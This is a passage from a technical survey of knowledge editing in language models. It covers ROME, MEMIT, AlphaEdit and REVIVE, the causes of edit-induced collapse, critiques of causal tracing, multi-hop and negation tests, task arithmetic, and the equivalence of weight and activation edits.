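| MEND, trained on CounterFact | 100.0 | 97.0 | 5.5 | 14.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

Nearly every editing method could make the model repeat the new answer, but most either failed on paraphrases or made the model give the new answer for neighbouring subjects too. ROME did well on both, although its paraphrase score doesn't show that the edit was weaker there. On average, the new answer was more probable than the true one by 98 percentage points on the original prompt and by 63 points on paraphrases.

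Longer texts show effects that these scores don't capture. After an edit stating that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine, the model generated text describing him as the inventor of the first vaccine, while still placing another physicist, Robert Millikan, in astronomy. But after an edit stating that Microsoft had developed the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, it generated text saying that Microsoft had used the game for years as a standard for Microsoft Office. Meng and colleagues call this essence drift, and it happened even though the loss includes a term meant to prevent it. Fifteen volunteers judged ROME's texts more consistent with the new facts than those from limited fine-tuning, but somewhat less fluent.

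### Writing thousands of facts with MEMIT

ROME changes one fact at a time. MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, writes many at once. It drops the strict requirement that W′k = v and minimises the squared error over old and new pairs together:

‖W′K₀ − V₀‖² + ‖W′K₁ − V₁‖²

where K₀ and V₀ are the old keys and values, and K₁ and V₁ are the new ones. Writing W′ = W + Δ and setting the derivative to zero gives

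(W + Δ)(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ) = V₀K₀ᵀ + V₁K₁ᵀ

Subtracting WK₀K₀ᵀ = V₀K₀ᵀ, the same assumption as in ROME, leaves

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where R = V₁ − WK₁ is the error on the new facts before the edit, and C₀ stands for K₀K₀ᵀ. In practice, C₀ is the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text, multiplied by a constant λ. A larger λ gives more weight to the old facts, and a typical value is 15,000.

MEMIT compromises between preserving old associations and storing new ones. In the two-dimensional example with C₀ the identity, it makes half the change that ROME makes, so (1, 0) goes to (0.5, 0.5) instead of (0, 1). Meng and colleagues suggest that ROME generalised slightly better than MEMIT with only a few edits because of its strict constraint.

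MEMIT also divides the work between layers, to keep the change to each one small. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, it edits layers 3 to 8:

1. For each fact, find a vector z that makes the model give the new answer when it replaces the residual stream at the subject's last token after layer 8.
2. Edit layer 3 so that its MLP supplies one sixth of the gap between the current stream and z.
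3. Run the model again, measure the remaining gap, and edit layer 4 to supply one fifth of it.
4. Continue in the same way until layer 8, which has to supply all of the remaining gap.

The model has to run again after each edit because changing one layer changes the keys and outputs of later layers. If every layer supplied exactly its share, each would close a sixth of the original gap.

Meng and colleagues compared the editors after writing 10,000 CounterFact statements into GPT-J.

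| Editor | Efficacy | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 |
| MEND | 15.7 | 18.5 | 83.0 |
| ROME, one fact after another | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |

At this scale, MEND's edits left the model almost unchanged, so its good locality is misleading. The fine-tuned model could no longer write coherent text, even though fine-tuning looks moderately successful. MEMIT remains a standard reference, and *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) uses it to represent methods that locate the layers that store a fact before editing them.

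### Sparing stored keys with AlphaEdit

MEMIT accepts some damage to old facts in exchange for learning new ones. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, try to avoid the damage by restricting the directions that an edit can read. They look for a projection matrix P such that PK₀ = 0. Multiplying any update Δ by P then leaves the old outputs unchanged:

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ + ΔPK₀ = WK₀

To build P, they compute the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ and keep those with an eigenvalue of zero, which are the directions that no stored key uses. Because P protects the old facts, the objective needs only the new ones and a term that keeps the update small:

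‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖²

Setting the derivative to zero gives

ΔP = RK₁ᵀP(K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. When Fang and colleagues edit in several rounds, they add a term that protects the facts from earlier rounds.

In the two-dimensional example, if (0, 1) is the only stored key, the edit can still use the direction (1, 0). If (0.6, 0.8) is stored as well, the two keys span the plane, and any edit would change the output for at least one of them. In real layers, the eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so Fang and colleagues, who collect keys from 100,000 facts, let the edit use every direction with an eigenvalue of at most 0.01. The protection is therefore approximate, and it covers only facts whose keys resemble those in the sample.

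They tested both methods on CounterFact with 2,000 edits, made in batches of 100.

| Model and editor | Efficacy | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, none | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |
| GPT-J, none | 16.2 | 18.6 | 83.1 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 98.6 | 95.5 | 63.6 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.8 | 96.4 | 75.5 |

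AlphaEdit was better on every measure, but locality in Llama 3 still fell by more than 20 points, so the theorem does not protect neighbouring facts in practice. Suresh and Hariharan (2026) obtained nearly the same three scores on the original models in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*. They also found that the method's advantage was not consistent across newer models and that performance declined after about 5,000 edits.

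### How one edit can wreck a model

Some edits destroy a model's general abilities immediately. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) found single ROME edits with this effect in all three models it tested. It measured the damage by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, and counted any value above 1,000 as collapse.

The ROME formula shows how this can happen. It divides by (C⁻¹k)ᵀk, so if this number is close to zero and the numerator is not, the update is huge. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, and Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, independently traced the small denominators to a mistake in ROME's published code. The derivation uses one key throughout, but the code used two:

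update = (v − Wkᵤ)(C⁻¹k̄)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k̄)ᵀkᵤ)

Here k̄ is the average key over texts with random prefixes, and kᵤ is the key from the prompt without a prefix. The two are usually similar. If they are not, C⁻¹k̄ and kᵤ can be nearly at right angles, which makes the denominator almost zero.

For example, let W and C be the identity again, with v = (0, 1) and k̄ = (1, 0), but kᵤ = (0.01, −1). The denominator is 0.01 and v − Wkᵤ = (−0.01, 2), so the edited matrix has rows (0, 0) and (200, 1). It sends kᵤ to (0, 1), so the edit works on its own prompt, but it ruins the output for almost every other key. For instance, it sends (1, 0) to (0, 200) and (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 120.8).

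In GPT-2 XL, Yang and colleagues found that the denominator averaged 0.04 for edits that caused collapse and 9.60 for normal ones, while the numerators differed only by a factor of about two. In nearly all the harmful cases in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the subject was a single token at the start of the prompt. The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, and its activations in these models are very different from those of later tokens. Adding a prefix moves the subject to a later position, so k̄ and kᵤ no longer match. Llama 3 and some other models avoid the problem because their software puts a special token before the prompt. When Yang and colleagues removed that token, these models collapsed too.

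Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, reproduced this in GPT-2 XL with three new edits. One made the model complete "China is located on the continent of" with "Antarctica". This edit raised perplexity about fiftyfold, and both the denominator and the size of the update were about a thousand times outside their normal range. The other two edits were controls. "Sri Lanka" also came first in its prompt but has more than one token, while "Germany" is a single token but came later, in "The capital of Germany is". Neither control edit noticeably harmed the model.

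The fix is to use the same key everywhere in the formula. The version with the averaged key, which Gupta and colleagues call r-ROME, returned all the measurements for the China edit to normal. Using the key without a prefix throughout also prevented collapse, so the mismatch caused the problem, not the choice of key. After 5,000 successive edits to GPT-J, r-ROME had an efficacy of 97.9%, compared with 62.4% for the original code. The mistake may therefore explain part of ROME's poor result in the comparison with MEMIT.

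The fix prevents the damage but does not always insert the fact. On the GPT-2 XL edits that had caused collapse, the corrected method kept perplexity near its original value, but its efficacy was only 5.2% because it stored the new value under the averaged key, and a prompt that begins with the subject produces a different key. When Yang and colleagues put a random prefix before the test prompts, efficacy rose to 100%, but generalization was only 16.9%.

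## Whether successful fact edits show where facts are stored

Meng and colleagues inferred that GPT models store facts in their middle MLP layers. Causal tracing, an experiment on activations, had suggested that these layers matter for recalling facts, and rewriting the layers' weights with ROME then changed the facts. Later researchers have questioned whether a successful edit is evidence of where the model stored the original fact, and whether edits change a model's knowledge or only its responses to certain prompts.

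### Causal tracing

Causal tracing is a form of denoising in which the corruption is random noise added to the embeddings of the subject's name. With the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", the noise makes "Seattle" much less likely. The experimenter then restores one activation at a time, at one layer and one token, to its value from the normal run. The score for that activation is its indirect effect:

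IE = P("Seattle" with noise and one activation restored) − P("Seattle" with noise)

Meng and colleagues averaged this over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring late layers at the last token of the prompt recovered much of the loss, as one would expect just before the model answers. Restoring activations at the last token of the subject's name also helped, which they had not expected. There, restoring the residual stream at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, and restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

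In a further test, they restored the stream at the subject's last token while holding the MLPs at that token at their noisy values. Restoring the lowest layers now had no effect, while restoring higher layers worked about as well as before. Freezing attention instead of the MLPs did not produce this difference. The early layers therefore seem to affect the answer through the MLPs above them.

From this, Meng and colleagues inferred that each middle-layer MLP receives an encoding of the subject and adds stored properties of that subject to the residual stream, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle-layer MLPs could store any fact. When they tried ROME at different layers and tokens of GPT-2 XL, its edits worked best at the subject's last token and generalised best around layer 18. They took this match with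 the tracing results as confirmation.

The tracing results alone don't establish where facts are stored. A restored activation contains everything that earlier layers added, so restoring it shows where information about the fact is present, but not which weights supplied it. The size of the MLP peak is also uncertain, since Zhang and Nanda found a much lower peak when they swapped tokens instead of adding noise.

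### Tracing does not predict where an edit will work

If edits succeed because they overwrite a stored fact, an edit should work best at the layer where tracing finds that fact. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this prediction separately for each of 652 CounterFact statements that GPT-J completed correctly. For many of these facts, tracing found the strongest effect outside layers 4 to 9, which ROME and MEMIT usually edit.

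They then edited each fact at layers 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28, and measured success by

rewrite score = (P after − P before) / (1 − P before)

where P is the probability of the new answer. If an edit raises it from 0.02 to 0.99, the score is 0.97/0.98, or about 0.99. The tracing effect for a layer was the share of the lost probability that restoring five adjacent MLP layers recovered, at whichever token gave the largest effect.

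At layer 6, the default for ROME in GPT-J, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also fitted regressions to predict the rewrite score. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

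These figures exaggerate the contrast. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so the layer variable mostly separates the last layer from the others and leaves little variation for tracing to explain. The results for other editing methods and goals are therefore more informative. Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with MEMIT and with fine-tuning of one or five layers, and devised four more editing problems that might fit the tracing results better. In their example, they prompt the model for the country where the Autonomous University of Madrid is located, and it correctly answers "Spain".

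| Editing problem | What the edit does |
|---|---|
| Error injection (the usual problem) | Raises the probability of a false answer, "Sweden" |
| Tracing reversal | Raises the probability of the answer that the model gives when the subject is noisy |
| Fact erasure | Lowers the probability of "Spain" |
| Fact amplification | Raises the probability of "Spain" |
| Fact forcing | Raises the probability of "Spain" when the subject is noisy |

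Across these problems and methods, the layer alone explained 58.5% of the variation on average. Adding causal tracing results raised the explained share by at most 3.2 percentage points, even though much of the variation remained unexplained. The relationship was clearest for fact forcing with fine-tuning, which has the same noisy input and the same goal as causal tracing, but tracing added only about 3 points there.

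The result also held for GPT-2 XL, for zsRE, for scores on paraphrases and neighbouring facts, and when Hase and colleagues located facts by zeroing activations instead of adding noise. It does not contradict the match that Meng and colleagues reported, because that match concerned averages. Middle layers can be good places to edit on average even if the tracing results for a given fact don't show which layer is best for editing it. But if edits to the middle layers worked because they replaced the stored fact, tracing results and edit success should also be related for individual facts.

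Both models are small by current standards and the prompts are short English statements, so the results could differ for larger models or other kinds of knowledge.

### How a layer can override a fact it does not store

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that other layers supply. Suppose the MLP in layer 17 adds 3 units of "Seattle" to the residual stream at the end of "Space Needle". If an edit makes layer 6 add 8 units of "Paris", the stream contains more "Paris" than "Seattle" and the model answers "Paris", even though the weights in layer 17 still contain the old fact.

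ROME is well suited to producing such an override because it runs the whole model while searching for the new value. Gradient descent keeps adjusting the value until it outweighs whatever the later layers add.

The maximum network shows the same problem without any competition between layers. Its first layer compares x with y, using the switches A and B. To make the network return the smaller number, one could exchange the two switches in the first layer. But one could also leave that layer alone and change the second:

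E = ReLU(D − 100B), F = ReLU(C − 100A)

For the input (3, 5), A = 0 and B = 2, so E = 0, F = 3, and the output is 3. This edit works for every pair of allowed inputs, although the second layer doesn't compare the numbers.

It is unsettled whether many layers of a transformer could hold the same fact. Meng and colleagues based their conjecture on earlier evidence that exchanging layers changes a transformer's behaviour very little. Hase and colleagues cite evidence that arbitrary exchanges do great damage, which would make the override surprising, and they leave testing the explanation to future work. They still think tracing is informative about where activations carry a fact, and credit it with revealing that the subject's last token matters. They object to using a successful edit as further evidence for the location, because the best place to change an answer may not be the place that normally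 produces it.

### Editing the lookup instead of the output

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, accept this criticism of causal tracing but not of localization in general. They argue that methods that score components by their effect on the output tend to select the parts that extract a fact and format it as an answer. Editing those parts may leave the fact in the residual stream, where the model can still use it to answer another kind of question. They instead looked for the MLPs that add the fact to the stream, which they call the fact lookup mechanism.

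For one of their datasets, which pairs each of 1,567 athletes with one of three sports, they trained probes to read the sport from the activations after each layer, and chose the layers where accuracy rose quickly. CounterFact has too many possible answers for such probes, so they used path patching instead. They first found the components that write the answer directly to the logits, then the MLPs that affect the answer most strongly through those components.

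They fine-tuned only the chosen parts of Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama 3 8B, and compared the results with fine-tuning the whole model and with fine-tuning a similar number of parameters chosen by causal tracing. They also asked about the same facts in multiple-choice form, to test whether an edit worked beyond the wording used in training. When they gave individual athletes a new sport, editing the lookup layers beat the other methods by more than 40% in how often the model chose the new answer. The advantage was small when they changed every athlete in one sport to golf.

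Guo and colleagues also checked whether the old facts could still be recovered. They retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. This recovered as much as 63% of the supposedly forgotten information after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. Only the task with individual athletes allowed a fair comparison, since relearning was too easy or too hard in the other tasks.

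Probes gave similar results. They could still decode the original sport from early layers with almost perfect accuracy after edits guided by causal tracing, but they mostly decoded the new sport after edits to the lookup layers. This evidence is less independent than the rest, because Guo and colleagues had used the same kind of probe to choose the lookup layers.

Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing predicts how well an edit works on its own prompt, while Guo and colleagues asked whether the edit carries over to other formats and resists relearning. Both found that output-based tracing is a poor guide to editing. The newer results suggest that localization can help if it identifies where a fact enters the residual stream, and that an edit is better evidence of where a fact is stored when the old answer becomes hard to recover by any method.

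### Using an edited fact in a longer chain

Someone who learns that the Space Needle is in Paris should also conclude that it is in France. *MQuAKE* (2023) introduced a benchmark that tests whether edits carry over to such consequences. Each question combines two to four facts, at least one of which has been edited. The edits are either invented or based on real changes in the world.

With the real changes, GPT-J recalled the new facts almost perfectly after editing with every method tested except fine-tuning. Yet the edited models did much worse on multi-hop questions than the unedited GPT-J. They did considerably better when allowed to write out their reasoning, which suggests that they could state the new fact but had difficulty using it internally. Performance fell further as the number of simultaneous edits grew. *PokeMQA* (2023) also checks the intermediate answers, because a model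 can reach the right final answer through wrong intermediate ones.

One reason to expect failures is that ROME's edit depends on the subject's key appearing at the edited layer, normally at the last token of the subject's name. That name appears in "In which country is the Space Needle?" but not in "In which city is the tower built for the 1962 World's Fair?", so the edit would apply to the second question only if the model worked out the subject before the edited layer.

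*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) tests these cases separately in GPT-J, with 240 two-hop questions that use the edited fact first and 359 that use it second. It also scores each hop on its own, to distinguish a failure to combine the two facts from a failed edit or damage to the unedited fact.

The problem persists in newer models. In *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, on invented edits from MQuAKE. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

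| Method | Edited fact, immediate answer | Multi-hop, immediate answer | Edited fact, with reasoning | Multi-hop, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 78.0 | 11.7 | 24.7 | 7.4 |
| MEMIT | 93.2 | 12.8 | 28.9 | 11.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 97.6 | 17.6 | 35.5 | 14.2 |
| Fine-tuning on direct questions | 100 | 23.7 | 99.3 | 27.1 |

Reasoning helped the edited GPT-J, but here it made even the edited facts hard to recall. One possible cause is that the new facts are implausible. In one example from a different training method, the model recalled the edited fact, called it fictional while reasoning, and went back to the original fact. But implausibility can't fully explain the results for ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit. Gao and colleagues also tested realistic updates, such as a company appointing a new chief executive, and reasoning reduced ROME's recall of these from 90.3% to 5.3%.

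Their own method trains the model to use each new fact:

1. Write a short background story that explains the change.
2. Have the model generate questions that require both the new fact and something it already knows.
3. Let a copy of the model answer them with the story in its prompt.
4. Train the edited model to give the same answers, usually without seeing the story.

With reasoning, this method reached 83.0% on the multi-hop questions. The same training on direct questions about the new facts, without practice in combining them, reached 60.8%, although recall of the facts themselves was nearly perfect with both. The method changes the weights through a trained LoRA adapter and does not involve locating where the old fact was stored.

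### The negation test

An edited model should also avoid giving the new answer when the prompt negates the fact. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) edited a model to give English as the first language of Danielle Darrieux, a French actress. When they prompted it with "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", it still answered "English". They also tried the reverse, editing with the negated statement and testing with the positive one.

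They ran nine editors, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, with 2,000 edits per dataset. The table shows the percentage of the time that Llama 3 8B produced the edit's target word, as a range across the editors.

| Dataset | Edited with "is", tested with "is" | Edited with "is", tested with "is not" | Edited with "is not", tested with "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 95.6–98.4 | 66.9–76.7 | 75.6–86.4 |
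| zsRE | 93.6–96.4 | 83.0–88.6 | 81.9–91.9 |
| MQuAKE | 77.9–96.7 | 52.4–64.9 | 67.3–81.8 |
| WikiCounterFact | 65.1–78.3 | 4.2–8.2 | 34.2–55.8 |

Only the values in the second column should be high. Liu and colleagues say that every method collapsed on every dataset, but on WikiCounterFact the models rarely gave the target after "is not". Even there, editing with a negated statement often made the models assert its positive version.

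They conclude that the edits link the subject to the target word and largely ignore the words in between. The design of these editors makes this likely, because the editors change the MLP's output at the subject's last token. A model that processes text from left to right computes this output before it reaches "is" or "is not", so the edited output is the same in both cases. Only later tokens and layers can reflect the negation.

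It is less clear how much of the failure comes from editing, because the results tables don't include the unedited model. If the unedited model often completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "French", it handles negation poorly even for facts it learned in training. It might also answer "English", which would be correct, since Darrieux's native language is French, but would count as a failure here.

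A second test avoids negation by asking the model whether the new statement is true or false. In Qwen2.5-7B, MEMIT had produced the target in 93.4% of CounterFact cases, but the model judged the new statements correctly in only 37.3%. On zsRE the figures were 96.5% and 48.8%. The correct answer was always "true", so the edited models often rejected statements that they would complete as intended. This agrees with Guo and colleagues' finding, from multiple-choice questions, that an edit can change the answer when a fact is asked about in one way while the old fact still determines the answer when it is asked about in another.

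### A thousand edits in a row

Edit success can also stay high in a model that no longer works. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 successive edits with several combinations of model and method, then tested the models on MMLU, where guessing scores about 0.25. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.6275 before editing.

Three of the five combinations fell to about chance: AlphaEdit on Qwen (0.2750), MEMIT on Mistral-7B (0.2425) and a strong LoRA setting on Mistral (0.2125). Edit success remained at 1.00 throughout, and locality looked normal. MEMIT on Qwen still scored 0.6050, so the same editor can do much more damage to one model than to another. This damage built up over many edits, unlike the immediate collapse that a single ROME edit can cause.

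These tests usually count an edit as successful if the new answer is more probable than the old one, which can be true even of a model that has lost most of its other abilities. The exact rate of failure is uncertain. Anand estimated the statistics for MEMIT and AlphaEdit from 20,000 samples instead of the usual 100,000, which may have made their edits more harmful. The third failure came from fine-tuning rather than from an editor that targets a stored fact.

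Anand's main experiment looked for subtler damage, using 174 facts that none of the edits had concerned. The model saw a passage that contradicted its own answer, and Anand measured

log P(passage's answer) − log P(model's own answer)

Before editing, this number varied widely between facts, because the model relied on some passages much more than others. After 1,000 MEMIT edits on Qwen, the number's standard deviation for passages making a false claim fell to 62% of its original value, compared with 98% after random weight changes of matched size. The model's accuracy when answering from a mixture of correct, outdated and misleading documents fell from 59.2% to 45.4%.

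MEMIT had changed five layers, and Anand tested each layer's change by applying it alone and by removing it while keeping the other four. Any single change had almost no effect on the standard deviation when applied alone, but removing any one undid only about half the effect of all five. Someone who had only tested each change alone would have concluded that none of them mattered.

### Why repeated edits destroy a model

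Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, explain the collapse using the singular value decomposition, which splits a weight matrix into a sum of simple parts:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part takes the input's component along v, multiplies it by the strength σ, and outputs the result along u. The u vectors are at right angles to each other, as are the v vectors. The dominant directions are those with the largest σ.

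In the MLP matrices of Llama 3 8B, keeping only the strongest directions, which account for 5% of the sum of the σ values, preserved about 63% of the model's performance on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. Random changes along these directions did far more harm than changes of the same size along the weakest ones.

Zhang and colleagues then made 2,000 MEMIT edits in 20 rounds. Performance held up for about ten rounds and had almost entirely collapsed by the twentieth. Meanwhile, the dominant directions rotated until they were nearly at right angles to the original ones.

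The rotation may partly result from the size of the accumulated update. In GPT-J, the norm of one edited matrix, a measure of its size, grew from 106 to 5,590 after 2,000 MEMIT edits. An update that much larger than the original matrix will determine the dominant directions. The experiment with equal-sized changes is better evidence that the directions matter, although it used random changes instead of real edits.

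Their remedy, REVIVE, filters the update from any existing editor. It first finds the smallest number k of dominant directions whose σ values add up to a chosen share of the total. It then writes the update as

ΔW = Σ aᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ

and sets aᵢⱼ to zero whenever i or j is at most k. The remaining update neither reads from nor writes to a protected direction. For example, suppose W has rows (10, 0) and (0, 1), and an editor wants to add 1 to all four entries. The σ values are 10 and 1, so protecting 90% of the total protects the first direction. REVIVE allows only the change to the bottom-right entry, and the new rows are (10, 0) and (0, 2).

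Like REVIVE, AlphaEdit restricts updates, but it derives the protected directions from a sample of facts rather than from the weights. Zhang and colleagues compared MEMIT with and without the filter after 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B.

| Editor | Efficacy | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0 | 9.4 | 89.7 |
| MEMIT | 62.3 | 55.0 | 48.1 |
| MEMIT with REVIVE | 95.6 | 84.6 | 62.2 |

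Models edited with REVIVE kept an average of 86% of their original performance on GLUE after 10,000 edits. Without REVIVE, MEMIT had collapsed by 3,000 edits and AlphaEdit after 8,000. REVIVE also kept the norm of the GPT-J matrix below 164, so its success doesn't show whether protecting the dominant directions matters more than limiting the size of the update.

Locality still fell by more than 27 points, so the edits also affected neighbouring facts. Zhang and colleagues did not use newer tests such as negation, so it is unclear whether edits made with REVIVE change the facts stored in the model or only its response to familiar prompts.

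## Behaviour directions in the weights, and when they equal an activation edit

Fine-tuning can change a single fact or a general behaviour, such as how positively a model writes about restaurants. Researchers can treat the resulting weight changes, a long list of numbers, as a direction and add or subtract it, much as they do with a steering vector. Some weight edits are mathematically identical to activation edits, and the cases where they differ show what each kind of edit can do that the other cannot.

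### Task arithmetic

Ilharco and colleagues introduced task arithmetic in 2022. If θ₀ stands for all of a model's original weights and θ for its weights after fine-tuning on some task, the task vector is

τ = θ − θ₀

Adding τ to the original weights reproduces the fine-tuned model. Subtracting it makes the model worse at the task, and adding the vectors for several tasks can give one model that does them all. Researchers can also combine vectors by analogy. Suppose they have film reviews with sentiment labels, but only unlabelled restaurant reviews. They can fine-tune three copies of a model and estimate the vector they are missing:

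τ(restaurant sentiment) ≈ τ(film sentiment) + τ(restaurant text) − τ(film text)

Researchers multiply each vector by a strength α and choose the α that works best. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) scores addition by average accuracy across tasks, and also compares this with a separate model for each task. It scores subtraction by how low accuracy on the target task can go while the model keeps at least 95% of its performance on a control task. A merged model should ideally match the separate ones, but according to *Escaping Optimization Stagnation* (2025), current ways of combining task vectors fall short of the method's full potential.

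The maximum network shows why the arithmetic can fail. Swapping the roles of A and B in its second layer makes it return the smaller number. The task vector τ for this change adds 100 to the weights from A to E and B to F, and subtracts 100 from those from B to E and A to F. The table shows the output on (3, 5) after adding different multiples of τ.

| Multiple of τ | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
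| Output on (3, 5) | 205 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 203 |

Only the original network and the fully edited network give sensible answers. Applying half the vector shuts both paths, and applying −1 or 2 times the vector makes a switch that should subtract from a path add to it instead.

Fine-tuning usually changes the weights of large models only slightly. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) tested whether task arithmetic works because a model's outputs respond almost linearly to such small changes, and found that this does not fully explain the results in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The paper argues that task arithmetic requires weight disentanglement, meaning that each task vector changes the model's outputs only on inputs from its own task. Fine-tuning a linear approximation of the model increased disentanglement and made task arithmetic work better.

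### Subtracting one fine-tuned model from another

A task vector includes everything the model learned from its training examples, such as their format and length. Contrastive weight steering, which Fierro and Roger introduced in 2025, tries to cancel these extra changes. The researcher fine-tunes one copy of the model to show a behaviour and another to show its opposite, then subtracts the weights:

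w = θ⁺ − θ⁻

For sentiment, the model might answer the same simple questions twice, once under an instruction to be cheerful and once under an instruction to be gloomy. The researcher would then fine-tune one copy of the model on each set of answers, leaving out the instructions. Changes common to both copies cancel in w, just as activations common to both prompts cancel in a steering vector built from contrasting prompts.

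Fierro and Roger compared weight steering with activation steering on sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Their test questions differed more from the training examples than those in earlier studies did. Activation steering was surprisingly weak on these questions, and weight steering worked better, especially at changing an answer's content and not only its tone. They found similar results with a model they had trained on greatest common divisor problems where the user's suggested answer was always right. They then tested it on problems where the suggested answer was always wrong.

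They also monitored training by measuring the cosine similarity between w and the weight changes from other fine-tuning runs. They could usually tell from this which runs had given a model an unwanted trait, without having to find a prompt that revealed it. They doubt that the similarity score alone, which may be unreliable, is much use for deciding what to do about a model.

The evidence for weight steering comes from fairly simple tasks. Fierro and Roger tried only one way of building steering vectors and checked side effects mainly with narrow multiple-choice tests. If further tests confirm weight steering's advantage, one reason may be that a fixed steering vector shifts every activation by the same amount, while the effect of changing a weight matrix depends on the input.

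### Edits that are identical in both forms

Consider one linear step in a network, which multiplies h by a matrix W and adds a bias b. If an editor changes these by ΔW and Δb, the output becomes

(W + ΔW)h + (b + Δb) = (Wh + b) + (ΔWh + Δb)

Every weight edit to this step therefore equals an activation edit that adds ΔWh + Δb to its output. An activation edit equals a weight edit only if it can be written this way with the same ΔW and Δb for every input. Adding a constant steering vector αv meets this condition, with ΔW = 0 and Δb = αv. A rank-one edit ΔW = ukᵀ adds (k·h)u, so it steers along u with a strength that depends on the input.

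Projecting a direction r out of the residual stream also has an exact counterpart in the weights. In matrix form, the projection replaces h with Ph, where P = I − rrᵀ. Suppose experimenters apply it after the embedding and after every attention and MLP step. They get the same result by replacing each embedding vector e with Pe, each matrix W that writes into the stream with PW, and each of the corresponding biases b with Pb. The proof follows the stream through the network:

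1. Both versions start with the same stream, Pe.
2. If the streams are equal before a step, that step computes the same internal activations z in both versions, however nonlinear it is.
3. The activation edit then gives P(h + Wz + b). Since h already has no component along r, Ph = h, and the result is h + PWz + Pb. The edited weights produce exactly this.

For example, let r = (0.6, 0.8), let W have rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), and let z = (0, 1). The original output Wz is (2, 1), and removing its component along r gives (0.8, −0.6). The edited matrix PW has rows (0.64, 0.8) and (−0.48, −0.6), and multiplying it by z gives the same vector.

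If r is a direction for sentiment, the edited model can no longer write along r on any prompt, although it may still represent sentiment along other directions. To hold the component along r at its average m instead of 0, the editor can add mr to every projected token embedding. No later step writes along r, so the value stays at m. The proof assumes that each matrix writes directly into the residual stream. Projecting the matrix is not enough in models such as Gemma 2, which rescale a layer's output before adding it to the stream.

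In the maximum network, B feeds only into F. Deleting the weight from B to F therefore has the same effect on the output as setting B to zero on every input, since F = C in both cases. Mean ablation, which fixes B at 17, is equivalent to deleting this weight and giving F a bias of −1,700. Resample ablation has no equivalent weight edit, because the replacement value changes from run to run.

Only the outputs are equal here. After the weight edit, B is still 2 on (3, 5), and a probe could still read it. If another neuron also took B as input, deleting this weight would remove only the path from B to F.

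### From a steering vector to selected components

A constant vector treats every input alike, and it does not show which parts of the model normally produce the behaviour. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, instead use a steering vector to decide how to edit each attention head and MLP neuron. They build one difference-in-means vector v for the output of each attention or MLP block. Each component that writes into the stream then gets a rank-one edit

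ΔW = λv̂k̂ᵀ

where v̂ is v scaled to length 1, k̂ is Wᵀv scaled to length 1, and λ is the strength. Since k̂ points along Wᵀv, the change in the component's output is

ΔWh = (λ / ‖Wᵀv̂‖) · v̂(v̂·Wh)

The factor v̂·Wh is how much the component already writes along v̂, so the edit rescales that part of the output and leaves the rest unchanged. If λ = −‖Wᵀv̂‖, the edited matrix is (I − v̂v̂ᵀ)W, which removes v̂ from the component's output completely.

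Suppose v̂ = (1, 0) represents positive sentiment, and a head writes (3, 2) on one input and (0, 2) on another. An edit that multiplies the first coordinate by 1.5 gives (4.5, 2) and (0, 2). Adding the steering vector (1.5, 0) gives the same result on the first input, but on the second it gives (1.5, 2), which adds positive sentiment where the head had written none.

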